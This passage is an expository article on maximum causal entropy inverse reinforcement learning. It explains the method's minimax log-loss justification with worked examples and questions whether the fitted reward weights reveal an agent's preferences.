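# Maximum causal entropy as worst-case optimal prediction of behavior, and whether it supports inferring values

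## What does a maximum causal entropy model predict, and where does its reward come from?

A maximum causal entropy model forecasts the behavior of an agent that makes a series of decisions, such as a driver choosing turns or a mechanic deciding which part of a broken-down car to test next. Fitting the model to records of past behavior produces a probability for every action in every situation and a set of weights, such as a penalty per mile of local road or per left turn. Together, the weights look like a description of what the agent wanted. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey introduced the method in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010). It belongs to inverse reinforcement learning, a family of techniques that infer a reward from behavior. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Gleave and Toyer called it the most popular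 formulation in that family.

### A driver on a road network

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) modeled taxi drivers in Pittsburgh in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and their set-up illustrates the basic terms. A *state* is the situation the agent is in. For the taxis it was one of over 300,000 road segments. An *action* is what the agent can do there, such as taking one of about 900,000 transitions at intersections. The *dynamics* are the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action. On a road map alone, the next state is predictable, since a left turn reliably leads to the street on the left. It becomes uncertain once the state includes traffic, because a driver who heads for the bridge might find it clear nine days in ten and jammed on the tenth.

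A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, such as "at this junction, turn left 70% of the time and go straight 30%". *Demonstrations* are the recorded behavior the modeler learns from. In the Pittsburgh study, these were GPS traces from 25 cab drivers over twelve weeks, which the researchers split into about 13,000 trips.

The last ingredient is the *feature*, a measured property of a state or action that the modeler totals over a behavior. The Pittsburgh model had 22, including the miles driven on each type of road and the number of left, right, hard left and hard right turns. Nothing else about a trip enters the model, so if a driver takes a longer route to avoid a street where an ex-wife lives, the model includes the extra miles but not the reason for them.

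### Two reasons to want a reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each state and action, and searches for the policy with the largest expected total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behavior and searches for a reward function that would explain it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell gave two uses for this, helping a machine acquire a skill from an expert and "ascertaining the reward function being optimized by a natural system".

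The first use is to copy or forecast behavior, and the second is to learn what the agent wants. Success means something different in each, though people easily confuse them because the same fitted reward seems to serve both. Suppose there are two reward functions, and each action on this road network has the same probability under both. Either one will do for forecasting trips, but the choice between them matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what the driver values.

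Forecasters use a reward instead of a table of what drivers do at each junction mostly because a reward is more compact. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, noted that the whole field of reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward is the most succinct and transferable definition of a task. Barnes and colleagues quantified the difference in size in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023). The correct turn at a junction depends on where the driver is going, so a table of policies needs an entry for every combination of state, action and destination. A reward attached to road segments needs one entry per state and action and serves all destinations. So a reward in a model doesn't by itself show that anyone set out to learn what drivers want.

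### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng began from an admission: they could drive competently, but they did not believe they could write down a reward function for driving well. They therefore supposed that some reward exists, that it is a weighted sum of known features, and that the weights w are unknown. Write μ for the list of expected feature totals under a policy. The expected total reward of that policy is then w·μ, each feature total times its weight, summed. (Abbeel and Ng discount later steps, which changes nothing in the argument.)

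A policy with the same expected feature totals as the expert therefore earns the same expected reward, whatever w is. If the two lists of totals are within a distance ε of each other, and w has length at most 1, the expected rewards differ by at most ε. The requirement that the model's expected feature totals equal the demonstrated averages is called *feature matching*. It makes it possible to match the expert's expected reward without knowing w, but Abbeel and Ng acknowledged that their algorithm "does not necessarily recover the underlying reward function correctly".

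Many different policies can also match the same feature averages. In an invented commute, a driver can take three routes from home to the office. A direct road takes 20 minutes. The other two routes share a five-minute drive to a junction, where a tunnel takes 5 more minutes and a riverside road takes 25, for totals of 10 and 30 minutes. The only feature is minutes driven, and the demonstrated average is 18.

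Anna produces that average by taking the tunnel on 60% of days and the riverside road on the other 40%. Ben takes the direct road on 80% of days and the tunnel on 20%, and he also averages 18 minutes. Infinitely many other behaviors give the same average. The *matching set*, written Γ, is the set of all behaviors whose expected feature totals equal the given averages, so it includes both Anna's and Ben's.

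Looking for a reward that makes the observed behavior optimal does not help. If minutes have any negative weight, the best policy is to take the tunnel every day, which averages 10 minutes. If they have a positive weight, the best policy is to take the riverside road every day, which averages 30. An average of 18 is optimal only if the weight is zero, and then every other policy is optimal too. Ziebart and colleagues write that usually no truly optimal policy matches the demonstrated totals, although many randomized policies do.

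Abbeel and Ng solved this by mixing policies, drawing one at random at the start of each trip and following it throughout. Any mixture with the right totals performs as well as the expert, which was their goal. But forecasting requires more, because a modeler who chose arbitrarily from Γ could end up predicting Ben's habits for Anna.

### The price of a wrong forecast

The usual measure of a forecast's error is *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what actually happened. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. The loss is 0.69 nats if the forecast gave the event probability 0.5, 4.6 nats if it gave 0.01, and infinite if it gave zero. Predicting Anna with Ben's policy leads to infinite loss, because Ben never takes the riverside road and Anna takes it two days in five.

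*Entropy* is the average log loss of a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. It is zero when the outcome is certain, 0.69 nats for a fair coin, and 1.10 nats for three equally likely routes. *Entropy, concentration, and learning* (2024), a primer, states that the best possible distribution for describing a distribution P is P itself, so no other forecast has a lower average loss.

Ben's behavior has an entropy of 0.50 nats and Anna's 0.67. The most uncertain behavior with an average of 18 minutes has an entropy of 1.07, and takes the tunnel with probability 0.44, the direct road with 0.32 and the riverside road with 0.24. Under the *principle of maximum entropy*, which goes back to the physicist Edwin Jaynes in 1957, the modeler should choose this behavior. The traditional reason is that the modeler knows only the average and should not pretend to know more. *Maximum Entropy Inverse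 Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) still gives this reason, and describes the choice as the least biased explanation of the data.

### Why the entropy has to be causal

In the invented commute, the driver learns nothing on the way. Real drivers do. They find out whether the bridge is jammed when they get near it, and a model of their choices has to respect the order in which things come to light. The tool for this is *causal conditioning*, marked with a double bar:

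P(A‖S) = ∏ₜ P(aₜ | s₁, …, sₜ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

Here A is the whole sequence of actions, S is the whole sequence of states, and the product runs over the time steps. Each action depends only on earlier actions and the states up to that moment. Ordinary conditional probability, P(A|S), would condition each action on all the states, including those that came after it.

Those later states should not inform predictions of earlier actions, because they did not influence those actions. A driver who decides at eight o'clock whether to head for the bridge does not know what the traffic there will be like at ten past, and neither does the forecaster. The road segments a car occupied later also reveal nearly every turn the driver made. Given the full record of states, the actions on a road map therefore have almost no uncertainty left, whatever the policy, so maximizing that uncertainty would be pointless.

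*Causal entropy* is the expected log loss that goes with causal conditioning:

H(A‖S) = E[−log P(A‖S)] = Σₜ H(aₜ | s₁, …, sₜ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

Causal entropy is the expected sum of the uncertainties about each action, given only the information available by the time of that action. It equals the expected total log loss of a forecaster who knows the policy perfectly and predicts each action just before it happens.

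Gleave and Toyer show the problem with maximizing the entropy of whole trips, states and actions together. This entropy is the causal entropy plus the uncertainty that comes from the dynamics, so maximizing it favors actions with unpredictable outcomes. The modeled driver heads for the bridge partly because the traffic there is unpredictable. When the dynamics are deterministic, the extra term is zero and the two approaches agree, which is why the Pittsburgh model of 2008, with its deterministic road map, did not need the causal version.

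### The optimization problem and its solution

The problem that Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey pose in 2010 is now short to state. Take the dynamics as known. Among all policies, find the one that

maximizes H(A‖S), subject to E[F(S,A)] = the demonstrated average of F,

where F is the list of feature totals. The resulting policy is the *maximum causal entropy model*, the member of the matching set with the greatest causal entropy.

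Constrained problems of this sort have a standard treatment. Each constraint gets a number, a *Lagrange multiplier*, which acts as a price on violating it, and the solver adjusts the prices until the constraints hold. With one multiplier per feature, collected in a list θ, the solution has this form:

Q(s,a) = θ·f(s,a) + E[V(next state)]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

Here f(s,a) denotes the features of taking action a in state s, and π(a|s) is the probability the policy gives to that action. Q is the *soft value* of an action, and V is the soft value of a state. They are computed backwards from the last step, where there is no next state and Q is just θ·f. Q at each step gives V at that step, which gives Q one step earlier. The expectation in the first line averages over the dynamics, so the bridge counts as mostly clear and sometimes jammed, and the driver cannot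 choose which. Replacing the log-sum-exp in the second line with an ordinary maximum turns the recursion into the textbook method for computing an optimal policy, which is why people describe the model as a softened version of optimal choice.

An iterative algorithm finds the weights θ. It starts with a guess, runs the backward pass to get a policy, then runs that policy forward to compute its feature totals. It raises the weight of any feature whose total is lower than in the demonstrations, lowers the weight of any whose total is higher, and repeats until the totals match. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that the same θ also maximizes the likelihood of the demonstrations among policies of this form.

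On the commute, the loop converges to θ = −0.0305 per minute. At the junction, the tunnel then has Q = −0.15 and the riverside road Q = −0.76, which gives the junction a soft value of 0.28. This is higher than both Q values because the soft value is the expected reward from there on (−0.37) plus the entropy still to come (0.65), so a state with open options scores higher than one without.

| Choice | Q | Probability |
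|---|---|---|
| At the junction: tunnel | −0.15 | 0.65 |
| At the junction: riverside road | −0.76 | 0.35 |
| At home: drive to the junction | 0.13 | 0.68 |
| At home: direct road | −0.61 | 0.32 |

Multiplying along each route returns the 0.44, 0.32 and 0.24 from before. Each extra ten minutes multiplies a route's probability by 0.74.

### From forecast to preference

The *recovered reward* is the weights θ multiplied by the features. The weights enter the derivation as the multipliers that enforce the matching constraints. We can derive the model without assuming that the driver dislikes extra minutes, computes soft values, or wants anything.

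The same equations also follow from assumptions about the agent. Gleave and Toyer describe the model as a demonstrator who maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomizing. Rawat and Rust explain that economists instead suppose people maximize a reward with a random part that only they can see, which gives the same probabilities if that part has a suitable distribution. Both readings treat θ as a fact about the agent, but this is an assumption that the entropy argument did not need.

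Ziebart and colleagues instead offer, as "one justification" for the approach, a theorem that the maximum causal entropy model has the smallest worst-case expected log loss of any forecast over the matching set. The emphasis on prediction fits their stated purpose. The doctoral thesis behind the method, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, 2010), starts from the problem of predicting human behavior from a small number of examples. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2013) call one application a "predictive solution for inverse optimal control" in the journal version of the work, *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes*.

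However, researchers also tend to read the weights as preferences. The Pittsburgh paper of 2008 already described its task as learning the taxi drivers' "collective utility function", and it converted the fitted weights into seconds to show the penalty for each kind of turn. The Google Maps researchers define inverse reinforcement learning as learning latent preferences from observed decisions. Morales and Ferreri (2026), in *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers*, fitted a close relative of the model, which treats each three-second maneuver as a separate choice, to 409 minutes of driving by pairs of people in small electric vehicles. They computed the features from the partner's recorded movements rather than predicted ones, "so that the weights describe the drivers' preferences". This is a sensible precaution against one source of error, but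 it assumes that the weights would otherwise describe preferences. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of route-choice research, object more generally that "matching observed paths is not the same as recovering preferences".

Anna and Ben show why the step needs an argument. Anna never takes the direct road and Ben takes it four days in five, but the fit gives both of them −0.0305 per minute because it uses only the average, which is 18 for both. A modeler could tell them apart by adding a feature for the direct road, but would first have to guess that the direct road matters. The theorem may well be an excellent reason to forecast with that number, but that leaves open whether it is a reason to believe the number is true of Anna.

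## Why does the most uncertain forecast have the smallest worst-case log loss?

The theorem that Ziebart and colleagues offer as a justification is easiest to follow when the agent chooses only once. Suppose a driver has three routes to work, which pass zero, one and two bakeries. The only feature is the number of bakeries passed, which averages 1.5 per trip in the records. A forecaster who knows only this average has to give each route a probability.

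Let *a* be the probability that the driver takes the route with no bakery. The three probabilities must sum to 1 and the expected number of bakeries must be 1.5, so the probabilities are (a, 0.5 − 2a, 0.5 + a), with *a* between 0 and 0.25. The matching set Γ is therefore a line segment. One end is (0, 0.5, 0.5), a driver who never takes the first route and splits evenly between the other two. The other end is (0.25, 0, 0.75), a driver who never takes the middle route.

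### The game

The forecaster moves first and names a distribution q over the actions. Then Nature, which is the game theorist's name for whatever fixes the driver's real behavior, picks any P in Γ. The driver acts according to P, and the forecaster's expected log loss is

E_P[−log q(X)] = −Σₓ p(x) log q(x).

Nature must pick P from Γ, but the forecaster may choose any distribution q. The forecaster wants a q that minimizes the largest expected loss over all P in Γ. Decision theorists call such a q a *robust Bayes act*, or a Γ-minimax act.

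Nobody supposes that drivers choose their routes to embarrass a forecaster. Letting Nature reply to q is just a way of asking for a guarantee that holds for every driver with the right average. (Whether such a guarantee is worth having is a further question, and the theorem's own expositors warn that minimax methods have problems.)

The forecast q = (0.2, 0.1, 0.7) has the right average, but if the driver splits evenly between the second and third routes, its log loss is 2.303 nats half the time and 0.357 the other half, an average of 1.330. The maximum entropy forecast, about (0.116, 0.268, 0.616), has an average loss of 0.901 nats against that driver and every other driver in Γ.

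### From codes to forecasts

Topsøe (1979), in *Information Theoretical Optimization Techniques*, described the game in terms of codes. An observer wants to transmit the results of repeated observations using as few digits as possible, but must choose a code without knowing how often each result will occur. In an efficient binary code, a result with probability 1/8 gets a codeword of three digits, because −log₂(1/8) = 3. Choosing codeword lengths therefore amounts to choosing a probability for each result, and the average length is the expected log loss in different units. Topsøe proved that when the set of possible distributions is convex and their entropies have a finite upper limit, the smallest worst-case average length equals that limit, and exactly one code achieves it.

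The idea spread slowly. Pfaffelhuber had arrived at it independently. Topsøe (2014), in *A Quantitative Theory of Cognition with Applications*, recalled that later authors often overlooked both works, and admitted to having learned of Pfaffelhuber's only about fifteen years earlier. The same game occurred to Peter Doyle in May 1982. In *Why maximize entropy?* (1982), he worried that it might be "rigged up to justify the maximum entropy distribution", since any point is the maximum of some function.

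The rules of the game specify only the log loss and the set of distributions that Nature may use. Entropy appears only when we solve the game.

The standard modern treatment is Grünwald and Dawid's *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory* (2004). They extended the result to other loss functions and gave a one-page proof for log loss with known feature averages.

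### The proof

The proof relies on the *information inequality*, which puts into symbols the earlier point that no forecast beats the true P on average:

E_P[−log q(X)] ≥ E_P[−log p(X)] = H(P), with equality only when q = p.

When outcomes follow P, no forecast q has a lower expected log loss than P itself. This follows from the inequality log t ≤ t − 1. Setting t = q(x)/p(x) and averaging over P gives E_P[log(q/p)] ≤ Σ p(x)(q(x)/p(x) − 1) ≤ 0, where the sum runs over the outcomes with p(x) > 0.

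Now let f(x) be the features of action x, and let τ be the demonstrated averages. Consider a forecast of exponential form,

p\*(x) = exp(θ·f(x)) / Z, where Z = Σₓ exp(θ·f(x)),

and choose the weights θ so that the forecast's own feature averages equal τ. Such weights exist under mild conditions. (An average of exactly two bakeries would require an infinite weight, for instance.) Write P\* for the behavior with these probabilities. It belongs to Γ because its averages match.

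**The loss is the same everywhere in Γ.** Taking logarithms, the loss on action x is

−log p\*(x) = log Z − θ·f(x).

This is a constant minus a weighted sum of the features. Its expected value under a behavior P therefore depends on P only through the feature averages, and those are τ for every P in Γ:

E_P[−log p\*(X)] = log Z − θ·τ.

The right-hand side does not depend on P, so P\* has the same expected loss under every P in Γ. A forecast with this property is called an *equalizer*. Since P\* is itself in Γ, and its expected loss under P\* is its entropy, the constant must be H(P\*).

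**P\* has the greatest entropy in Γ.** For any P in Γ, the information inequality gives H(P) ≤ E_P[−log p\*(X)], which equals H(P\*). This shows, without assuming it at the start, that an exponential forecast with the right averages is the maximum entropy distribution.

**Every other forecast has a worse worst case.** Take any rival q. Nature could always reply with P\*, so

max over P in Γ of E_P[−log q(X)] ≥ E_{P\*}[−log q(X)] ≥ H(P\*),

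and the second inequality is strict unless q = p\*. The worst case of p\* is exactly H(P\*), because its loss never varies. Hence p\* is the unique robust Bayes act, which completes the proof.

For the last step, it is enough that q does worse than p\* against one driver, P\*, because q's worst-case loss is at least its loss against P\*. Topsøe's version also shows that q's worst-case loss is at least H(P\*) + D(P\*‖q), where D(P‖q) = E_P[log p(X) − log q(X)] is the *divergence*, the extra loss from forecasting q when the truth is P.

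The proof also holds when the rival q lies outside Γ. Doyle at first required the forecaster to choose a distribution that satisfied the constraints, then realized this was unnecessary. Grünwald and Dawid also point out that the best forecast has the right averages even though the rules don't require it to.

### Checking the numbers

With r = exp(θ), the probabilities of the three routes are proportional to 1, r and r². Setting the average number of bakeries to 1.5 gives r² − r − 3 = 0, so r = (1 + √13)/2 ≈ 2.303 and θ ≈ 0.834. The total Z is 8.606, so the probabilities are 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616. The losses are 2.152, 1.318 and 0.484 nats, so each additional bakery lowers the loss by 0.834 nats.

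The table gives the expected losses of the two forecasts against four drivers in Γ.

| True behavior | Its entropy | Loss of maximum entropy forecast | Loss of (0.2, 0.1, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.901 | 1.330 |
| (0.116, 0.268, 0.616) | 0.901 | 0.901 | 1.023 |
| (0.2, 0.1, 0.7) | 0.802 | 0.901 | 0.802 |
| (0.25, 0, 0.75) | 0.562 | 0.901 | 0.670 |

The rival has the lower loss in the last two rows, and more generally whenever the driver takes the first route more than about 16% of the time, which covers roughly a third of the segment. But the maximum entropy forecast's loss never exceeds 0.901, while Topsøe's bound puts the rival's worst case at no less than 1.023, the figure in the second row, and its true worst case is 1.330. The theorem concerns this worst case and does not make the maximum entropy forecast the best one against each driver, or even against most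 drivers.

It may seem odd that a driver with an entropy of 0.562 costs the forecaster as much as one with an entropy of 0.901. The explanation is an identity on which Topsøe built his proofs:

expected loss = entropy of the true behavior + divergence of the forecast from it.

For the driver who splits evenly, 0.693 of the 0.901 nats of expected loss would remain even if the forecaster knew the driver's probabilities. The other 0.208 comes from not knowing which driver this is. For (0.25, 0, 0.75), the two parts are 0.562 and 0.339. Within Γ, a more predictable driver makes the first part smaller and the second part larger by the same amount, so the total stays at 0.901 nats.

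The same happens in the commute with the tunnel and the riverside road if we treat it as a single choice among three routes. The maximum entropy forecast has a log loss of 1.07 nats a day for both Anna and Ben, although Ben is more predictable.

### The cheapest equalizer

An equalizer forecast is not always optimal. A forecaster who gives each of the three routes a probability of one third loses log 3 = 1.099 nats against every driver, but another forecast has a smaller worst-case loss.

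In the example, moving along Γ takes two units of probability from the middle route for every unit it adds to each of the other two. The expected loss stays fixed under this move only if the middle route's loss is halfway between the other two, so the equalizers are the forecasts whose three losses are evenly spaced. These forecasts again have the exponential form, and θ can take any value. The uniform forecast is the case θ = 0. Topsøe remarks that the exponential family appears quite naturally in a search for codes whose average length is the same for every allowed distribution.

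The forecaster must still choose among equalizers, each with its own constant loss, log Z − 1.5θ. The loss is 1.099 at θ = 0, falls to 0.901 at θ = 0.834, and rises to 0.991 by θ = 1.5. Its slope at any θ is the forecast's average number of bakeries minus 1.5. The slope is zero at the lowest point, so the forecast there matches the demonstrated average of 1.5. Feature matching therefore both describes what the forecaster knows about the driver and identifies the equalizer with the smallest loss.

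The demonstrations have an average of 1.5, so log Z − 1.5θ is also the forecast's average log loss on the recorded trips. Fitting θ by maximum likelihood therefore gives the same answer.

### Why it does not matter who moves first

Suppose Nature must announce P first. The forecaster then replies with q = P and has an expected loss of H(P), so the largest loss Nature can force is the largest entropy of any distribution in Γ. Game theorists call this value the *maximin*. The value of the original game, in which the forecaster moves first, is the *minimax*. The maximin can never exceed the minimax, because seeing the other player's move before choosing cannot leave a player worse off.

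In this game the two values are equal, both being H(P\*), or 0.901 nats in the example. Many other games have a gap between them. For example, in rock-paper-scissors with no randomizing, whoever moves second always wins. If Nature plays P\* and the forecaster plays p\*, neither can do better by changing move alone. Such a pair is called a *saddle point*. Maximizing entropy works because, at a saddle point, the distribution that solves Nature's problem of finding the most uncertain member of Γ also solves the forecaster's problem of finding the safest forecast.

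John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem suggests that the two values should agree, but it does not directly prove it. Grünwald (2013) points out in *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through* that the classical theorem does not cover an arbitrary convex set of strategies for Nature. Log loss can also be infinite, which adds another difficulty. When Wu and Farnia (2026) extended the result to the matrices that describe quantum states, in *The Maximum von Neumann Entropy Principle*, they avoided infinite loss by keeping every matrix a fixed distance away from zero. They could then apply a general theorem that requires closed, bounded and convex sets of moves on both sides, and a continuous loss that is linear in Nature's move and convex in the forecaster's. When the feature averages are known, the equalizer argument reaches the saddle point without either theorem.

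### What convexity contributes

A set of behaviors is *convex* if it contains every mixture of its members. Γ is convex because mixing behaviors mixes their feature averages in the same proportions. For example, if two drivers each average 1.5 bakeries, any mixture of their behaviors also averages 1.5.

The most uncertain forecast may not have the smallest worst-case log loss if the set of possible habits is not convex. Suppose the forecaster learns that the driver is one of two people, whose habits are (0, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.25, 0, 0.75). The set containing only these two habits is not convex. The first habit is the more uncertain, with an entropy of 0.693, but using it as the forecast makes the worst-case loss infinite, because it gives the first route zero probability and the second person takes that route one day in four.

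The safest forecast is still (0.116, 0.268, 0.616), with a worst-case expected loss of 0.901 nats. For a fixed forecast, the expected loss changes linearly along the segment between the two people, so it is always highest at one end. Guarding against the two ends therefore also guards against everyone in between, and the minimax is unchanged. The maximin drops to 0.693 because Nature can no longer choose the most uncertain mixture. Topsøe mentions an extreme case, the set of all behaviors that take one action with certainty. Each has zero entropy, but their mixtures include every possible behavior.

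Letting Nature choose between the two people at random would close the gap. Grünwald and Dawid observe that when Γ is convex, Nature never needs to randomize, because Γ already contains the average of any random choice of behaviors, and that average produces the same expected loss.

Convexity also gives a proof that works when the constraints are not exact averages. Start at the maximum entropy behavior P\* and move a small step toward any other P in the set. Convexity keeps the step inside the set, so the entropy cannot rise. But the rate at which entropy changes at the start of that step is

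E_P[−log p\*(X)] − H(P\*),

so this quantity must be zero or negative, and p\* never costs more than H(P\*) against anyone in the set. When the constraints are exact averages and P\* gives every action some probability, a small step in the opposite direction stays inside Γ too. The rate then has to be zero, which is the equalizer property again.

The more general guarantee is useful when the averages are only estimates. Álvarez, Mazuelas and colleagues (2025) used it in *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities* to label data with rough rules, such as guessing from particular words whether a film review is favorable. Their features can record whether each rule is wrong, so the averages are the rules' error rates. They know these rates only to within a margin, so they chose the label probabilities that minimize the worst-case expected log loss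 over all distributions whose error rates fall within the margins.

If the bakery records showed only that the average lay between 1.4 and 1.6, the same approach would give the maximum entropy forecast for 1.4, about (0.154, 0.292, 0.554). Its expected loss would no longer be constant, but it would be at most 0.975 nats, reached when the true average is 1.4, and would fall to 0.847 nats when the true average is 1.6.

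## How does the result carry over to actions taken one after another?

If every turn on a road map leads to a predictable street, a whole route can be treated as one choice, and the theorem for single choices applies unchanged. This fails when chance affects where the agent ends up, because the record then mixes the agent's choices with outcomes nobody chose. The forecaster should be judged only on how well it predicts the choices.

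A two-step game shows the difference. The agent first picks "stay" or "go". Staying always leads to state X, while going leads to X or Y with equal probability. In either state, the agent then picks *a* or *b*. The only feature is whether the agent picks *b* in Y, and its average in the demonstrations is 7/24.

Let p be the probability that the agent goes and u the probability that it picks *b* when in Y. The agent reaches Y with probability p/2, and its choice in X doesn't affect the feature, so the feature averages pu/2. The matching set Γ therefore contains every agent with pu = 7/12. These agents range from one that always goes and picks *b* in Y with probability 7/12 to one that goes with probability 7/12 and always picks *b* in Y.

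### The theorem and its missing minus sign

The sequential result is Theorem 3 in the 2010 paper by Ziebart and colleagues. The game is the same as for a single choice, except that the forecast q now gives the probability of each next action after every possible history, and Nature replies with a policy P from Γ. The states follow the known dynamics, and the forecaster pays the total log loss on the actions. The theorem states that the maximum causal entropy policy is the forecast with the smallest worst-case expected loss. In symbols, it solves

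min over q, max over P in Γ, of −Σ P(A‖S) T(S‖A) log q(A‖S).

The sum runs over all sequences of states and actions. T(S‖A) is the product of each state's probability under the dynamics, given what came before it, so P(A‖S) T(S‖A) is the probability of the whole sequence. Only the forecast of the actions appears inside the logarithm, so failing to predict whether "go" will lead to X or Y adds nothing to the forecaster's loss.

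The formula in the 2010 paper has no minus sign, which must be a misprint. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so without the sign a forecaster would score better by giving less probability to what happens. Every agent in the stay-or-go game goes at least 7/12 of the time, so a forecaster could push the printed quantity to minus infinity by declaring that the agent never goes. The theorem is worded in terms of minimizing log loss, and later papers include the sign. *Maximum Causal Entropy Correlated Equilibria for Markov Games* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2011) has it in a version for several interacting players, and *Robust Entropy-regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2021) has it when restating the guarantee.

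### The same game with the roles reversed

The 2010 paper states that the theorem follows from Grünwald and Dawid's work, but does not write out a proof. *Discriminative System Identification via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Chen and Ziebart, 2013) sets out the game more clearly, though for the opposite problem, *system identification*. There, an engineer knows the rule that steers a machine (the policy) and wants to predict how the machine will respond (the dynamics).

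The engineer first estimates the dynamics. An adversary then picks the true dynamics from those that match statistics of past behavior, and the engineer is scored by the total log loss on the observations. To turn this into a game about forecasting an agent, we swap the two processes.

| | Chen and Ziebart's game | Forecasting an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Known | the control policy | the dynamics |
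| Unknown | the dynamics | the policy |
| Forecast at each step | the next observation | the next action |
| Nature must match | statistics of past runs | average feature totals |
| Nature's best reply | dynamics with the most causal entropy | policy with the most causal entropy |

Their proof has two steps. First, they use Lagrangian duality to reverse the order of play. Then, as in the single-choice game, an engineer who moves second predicts with the true dynamics, so the adversary picks the dynamics with the most causal entropy. This argument holds whichever of the two processes is unknown. Accordingly, the abstract of the 2013 journal article by Ziebart and colleagues describes the principle as a way to estimate an unknown process from its interactions with a known one.

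Reversing the order of play normally requires Nature's set of moves to be convex. Whether maximizing causal entropy is a convex problem depends on the variables used to describe a policy. Gleave and Toyer therefore rightly warn that it is not convex in general, and Ziebart and colleagues, who use different variables, rightly call it convex.

The two extreme agents in the stay-or-go game have (p, u) equal to (1, 7/12) and (7/12, 1). Averaging these numbers gives an agent with p = u = 19/24, whose feature average is 0.313 rather than 7/24 (0.292). The set is therefore not convex in the probabilities of individual actions. If a coin flip instead decides before each game which of the two agents will play, the feature average is exactly 7/24, and an observer sees an agent who goes with probability 19/24 and picks *b* in Y with probability 14/19. The coin flip averages the probabilities of whole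 action sequences, P(A‖S), which are the variables Ziebart and colleagues use.

### Why every matching agent costs the same

The equalizer argument from the single-choice case also works for sequences, and it avoids the question of convexity altogether. It starts from the soft values. The model gives an action the probability exp(Q − V), and Q is the immediate reward plus the expected soft value of the next state. Taking logarithms gives the loss on one action:

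−log π(aₜ|sₜ) = V(sₜ) − θ·f(sₜ,aₜ) − E[V(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ,aₜ].

At the last step there is no next state, so the final term drops out. (V also depends on how many steps remain, which the notation leaves out.)

Now add up the losses along one sequence. Every state after the first appears twice. Its own step contributes its actual soft value with a plus sign, and the step before contributes the value that the model expected, with a minus sign. Writing F for the sequence's feature totals,

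total loss = V(s₁) − θ·F + Σₜ (V(sₜ₊₁) − E[V(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ,aₜ]).

With a single choice, the last sum is empty and this reduces to the earlier formula, log Z − θ·f. In a longer sequence, the last sum measures luck, meaning how far the soft values of the states the agent reached were above or below their expected values under the dynamics.

Next, take the average over everything that can happen when a real agent follows some policy P in Γ. *This is the step that uses the true dynamics.* If the next state really follows the probabilities in the model, then its actual soft value equals the expected one on average, whatever the agent has done so far. Each bracket averages to zero, the V terms cancel all along the sequence, and the result is

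E_P[total loss] = E[V(s₁)] − θ·τ,

where τ is again the list of demonstrated averages. The agent's choices cannot affect the first state, and the feature totals average τ for every agent in Γ. So the expected loss is the same for all of them. With the wrong dynamics the brackets need not vanish, a problem that *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) studies from the side of the learned policy's performance.

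This works even if the agent doesn't resemble the model. The model's predictions depend only on the current state, but the real agent might remember everything that has happened, alternate between two habits, or never randomize. The brackets still average to zero because the next state depends only on the current state and action, however the agent chose that action.

The rest of the proof follows the single-choice version, once we apply the information inequality to each action, given the history before it. The constant is H(P\*), the causal entropy of the maximum causal entropy policy P\*, and no rival forecast has a lower worst case. A rival can tie only by giving the same probabilities as the model in every situation that can actually arise. (In situations that never arise, it can forecast anything.)

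Gleave and Toyer use the same cancellation to show that matching features and maximizing likelihood lead to the same weights. They single out the use of the dynamics as the critical step because it can fail in a finite set of demonstrations, where the observed transitions need not match the dynamics exactly. For instance, an agent who always goes might reach Y in 60 of 100 recorded games. Even if the feature average were still 7/24, the average loss over those games would be 0.139 nats above the constant. The error shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows.

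Their version of the method also discounts later steps. The cancellation still holds if the log loss has the same discount, but then the guarantee covers a loss in which late mistakes count for less. If behavior goes on forever without discounting, the total loss would usually be infinite. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* therefore defines causal entropy as a long-run average per step, and the corresponding guarantee would naturally cover the loss per step.

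### Checking it on the stay-or-go game

The backward pass starts with the second choice. In X, neither action has a reward, so each has probability 1/2 and V(X) = ln 2. In Y, action *b* has reward θ and *a* has none. With θ = ln 7, V(Y) = ln(1 + 7) = ln 8 and *b* has probability 7/8.

At the first choice, staying has the soft value of X, which is ln 2. Going has the average of the two soft values, ½ ln 2 + ½ ln 8 = ln 4. The starting state therefore has V = ln(2 + 4) = ln 6, and the probability of going is 4/6, or 2/3. The feature average is 2/3 × 1/2 × 7/8 = 7/24, as required, so θ = ln 7 is the right weight. The equalizer formula then puts the expected loss at

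ln 6 − (7/24) ln 7 = 1.792 − 0.568 = 1.224 nats.

We can check this directly for the agent who always goes and picks *b* in Y with probability 7/12. The log loss on the first action is always −ln(2/3) = 0.405 nats. Half the time the agent lands in X, where the loss on the second action is 0.693 whichever action it takes. The other half, it lands in Y, where the loss is 0.134 for *b* and 2.079 for *a*, an average of 0.944. The total is 0.405 + ½(0.693) + ½(0.944), which is again 1.224.

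The table adds the model's own policy and the agent at the other extreme. All three agents choose evenly among the actions available in X, which affects their entropy but not the forecaster's loss. The figures are rounded.

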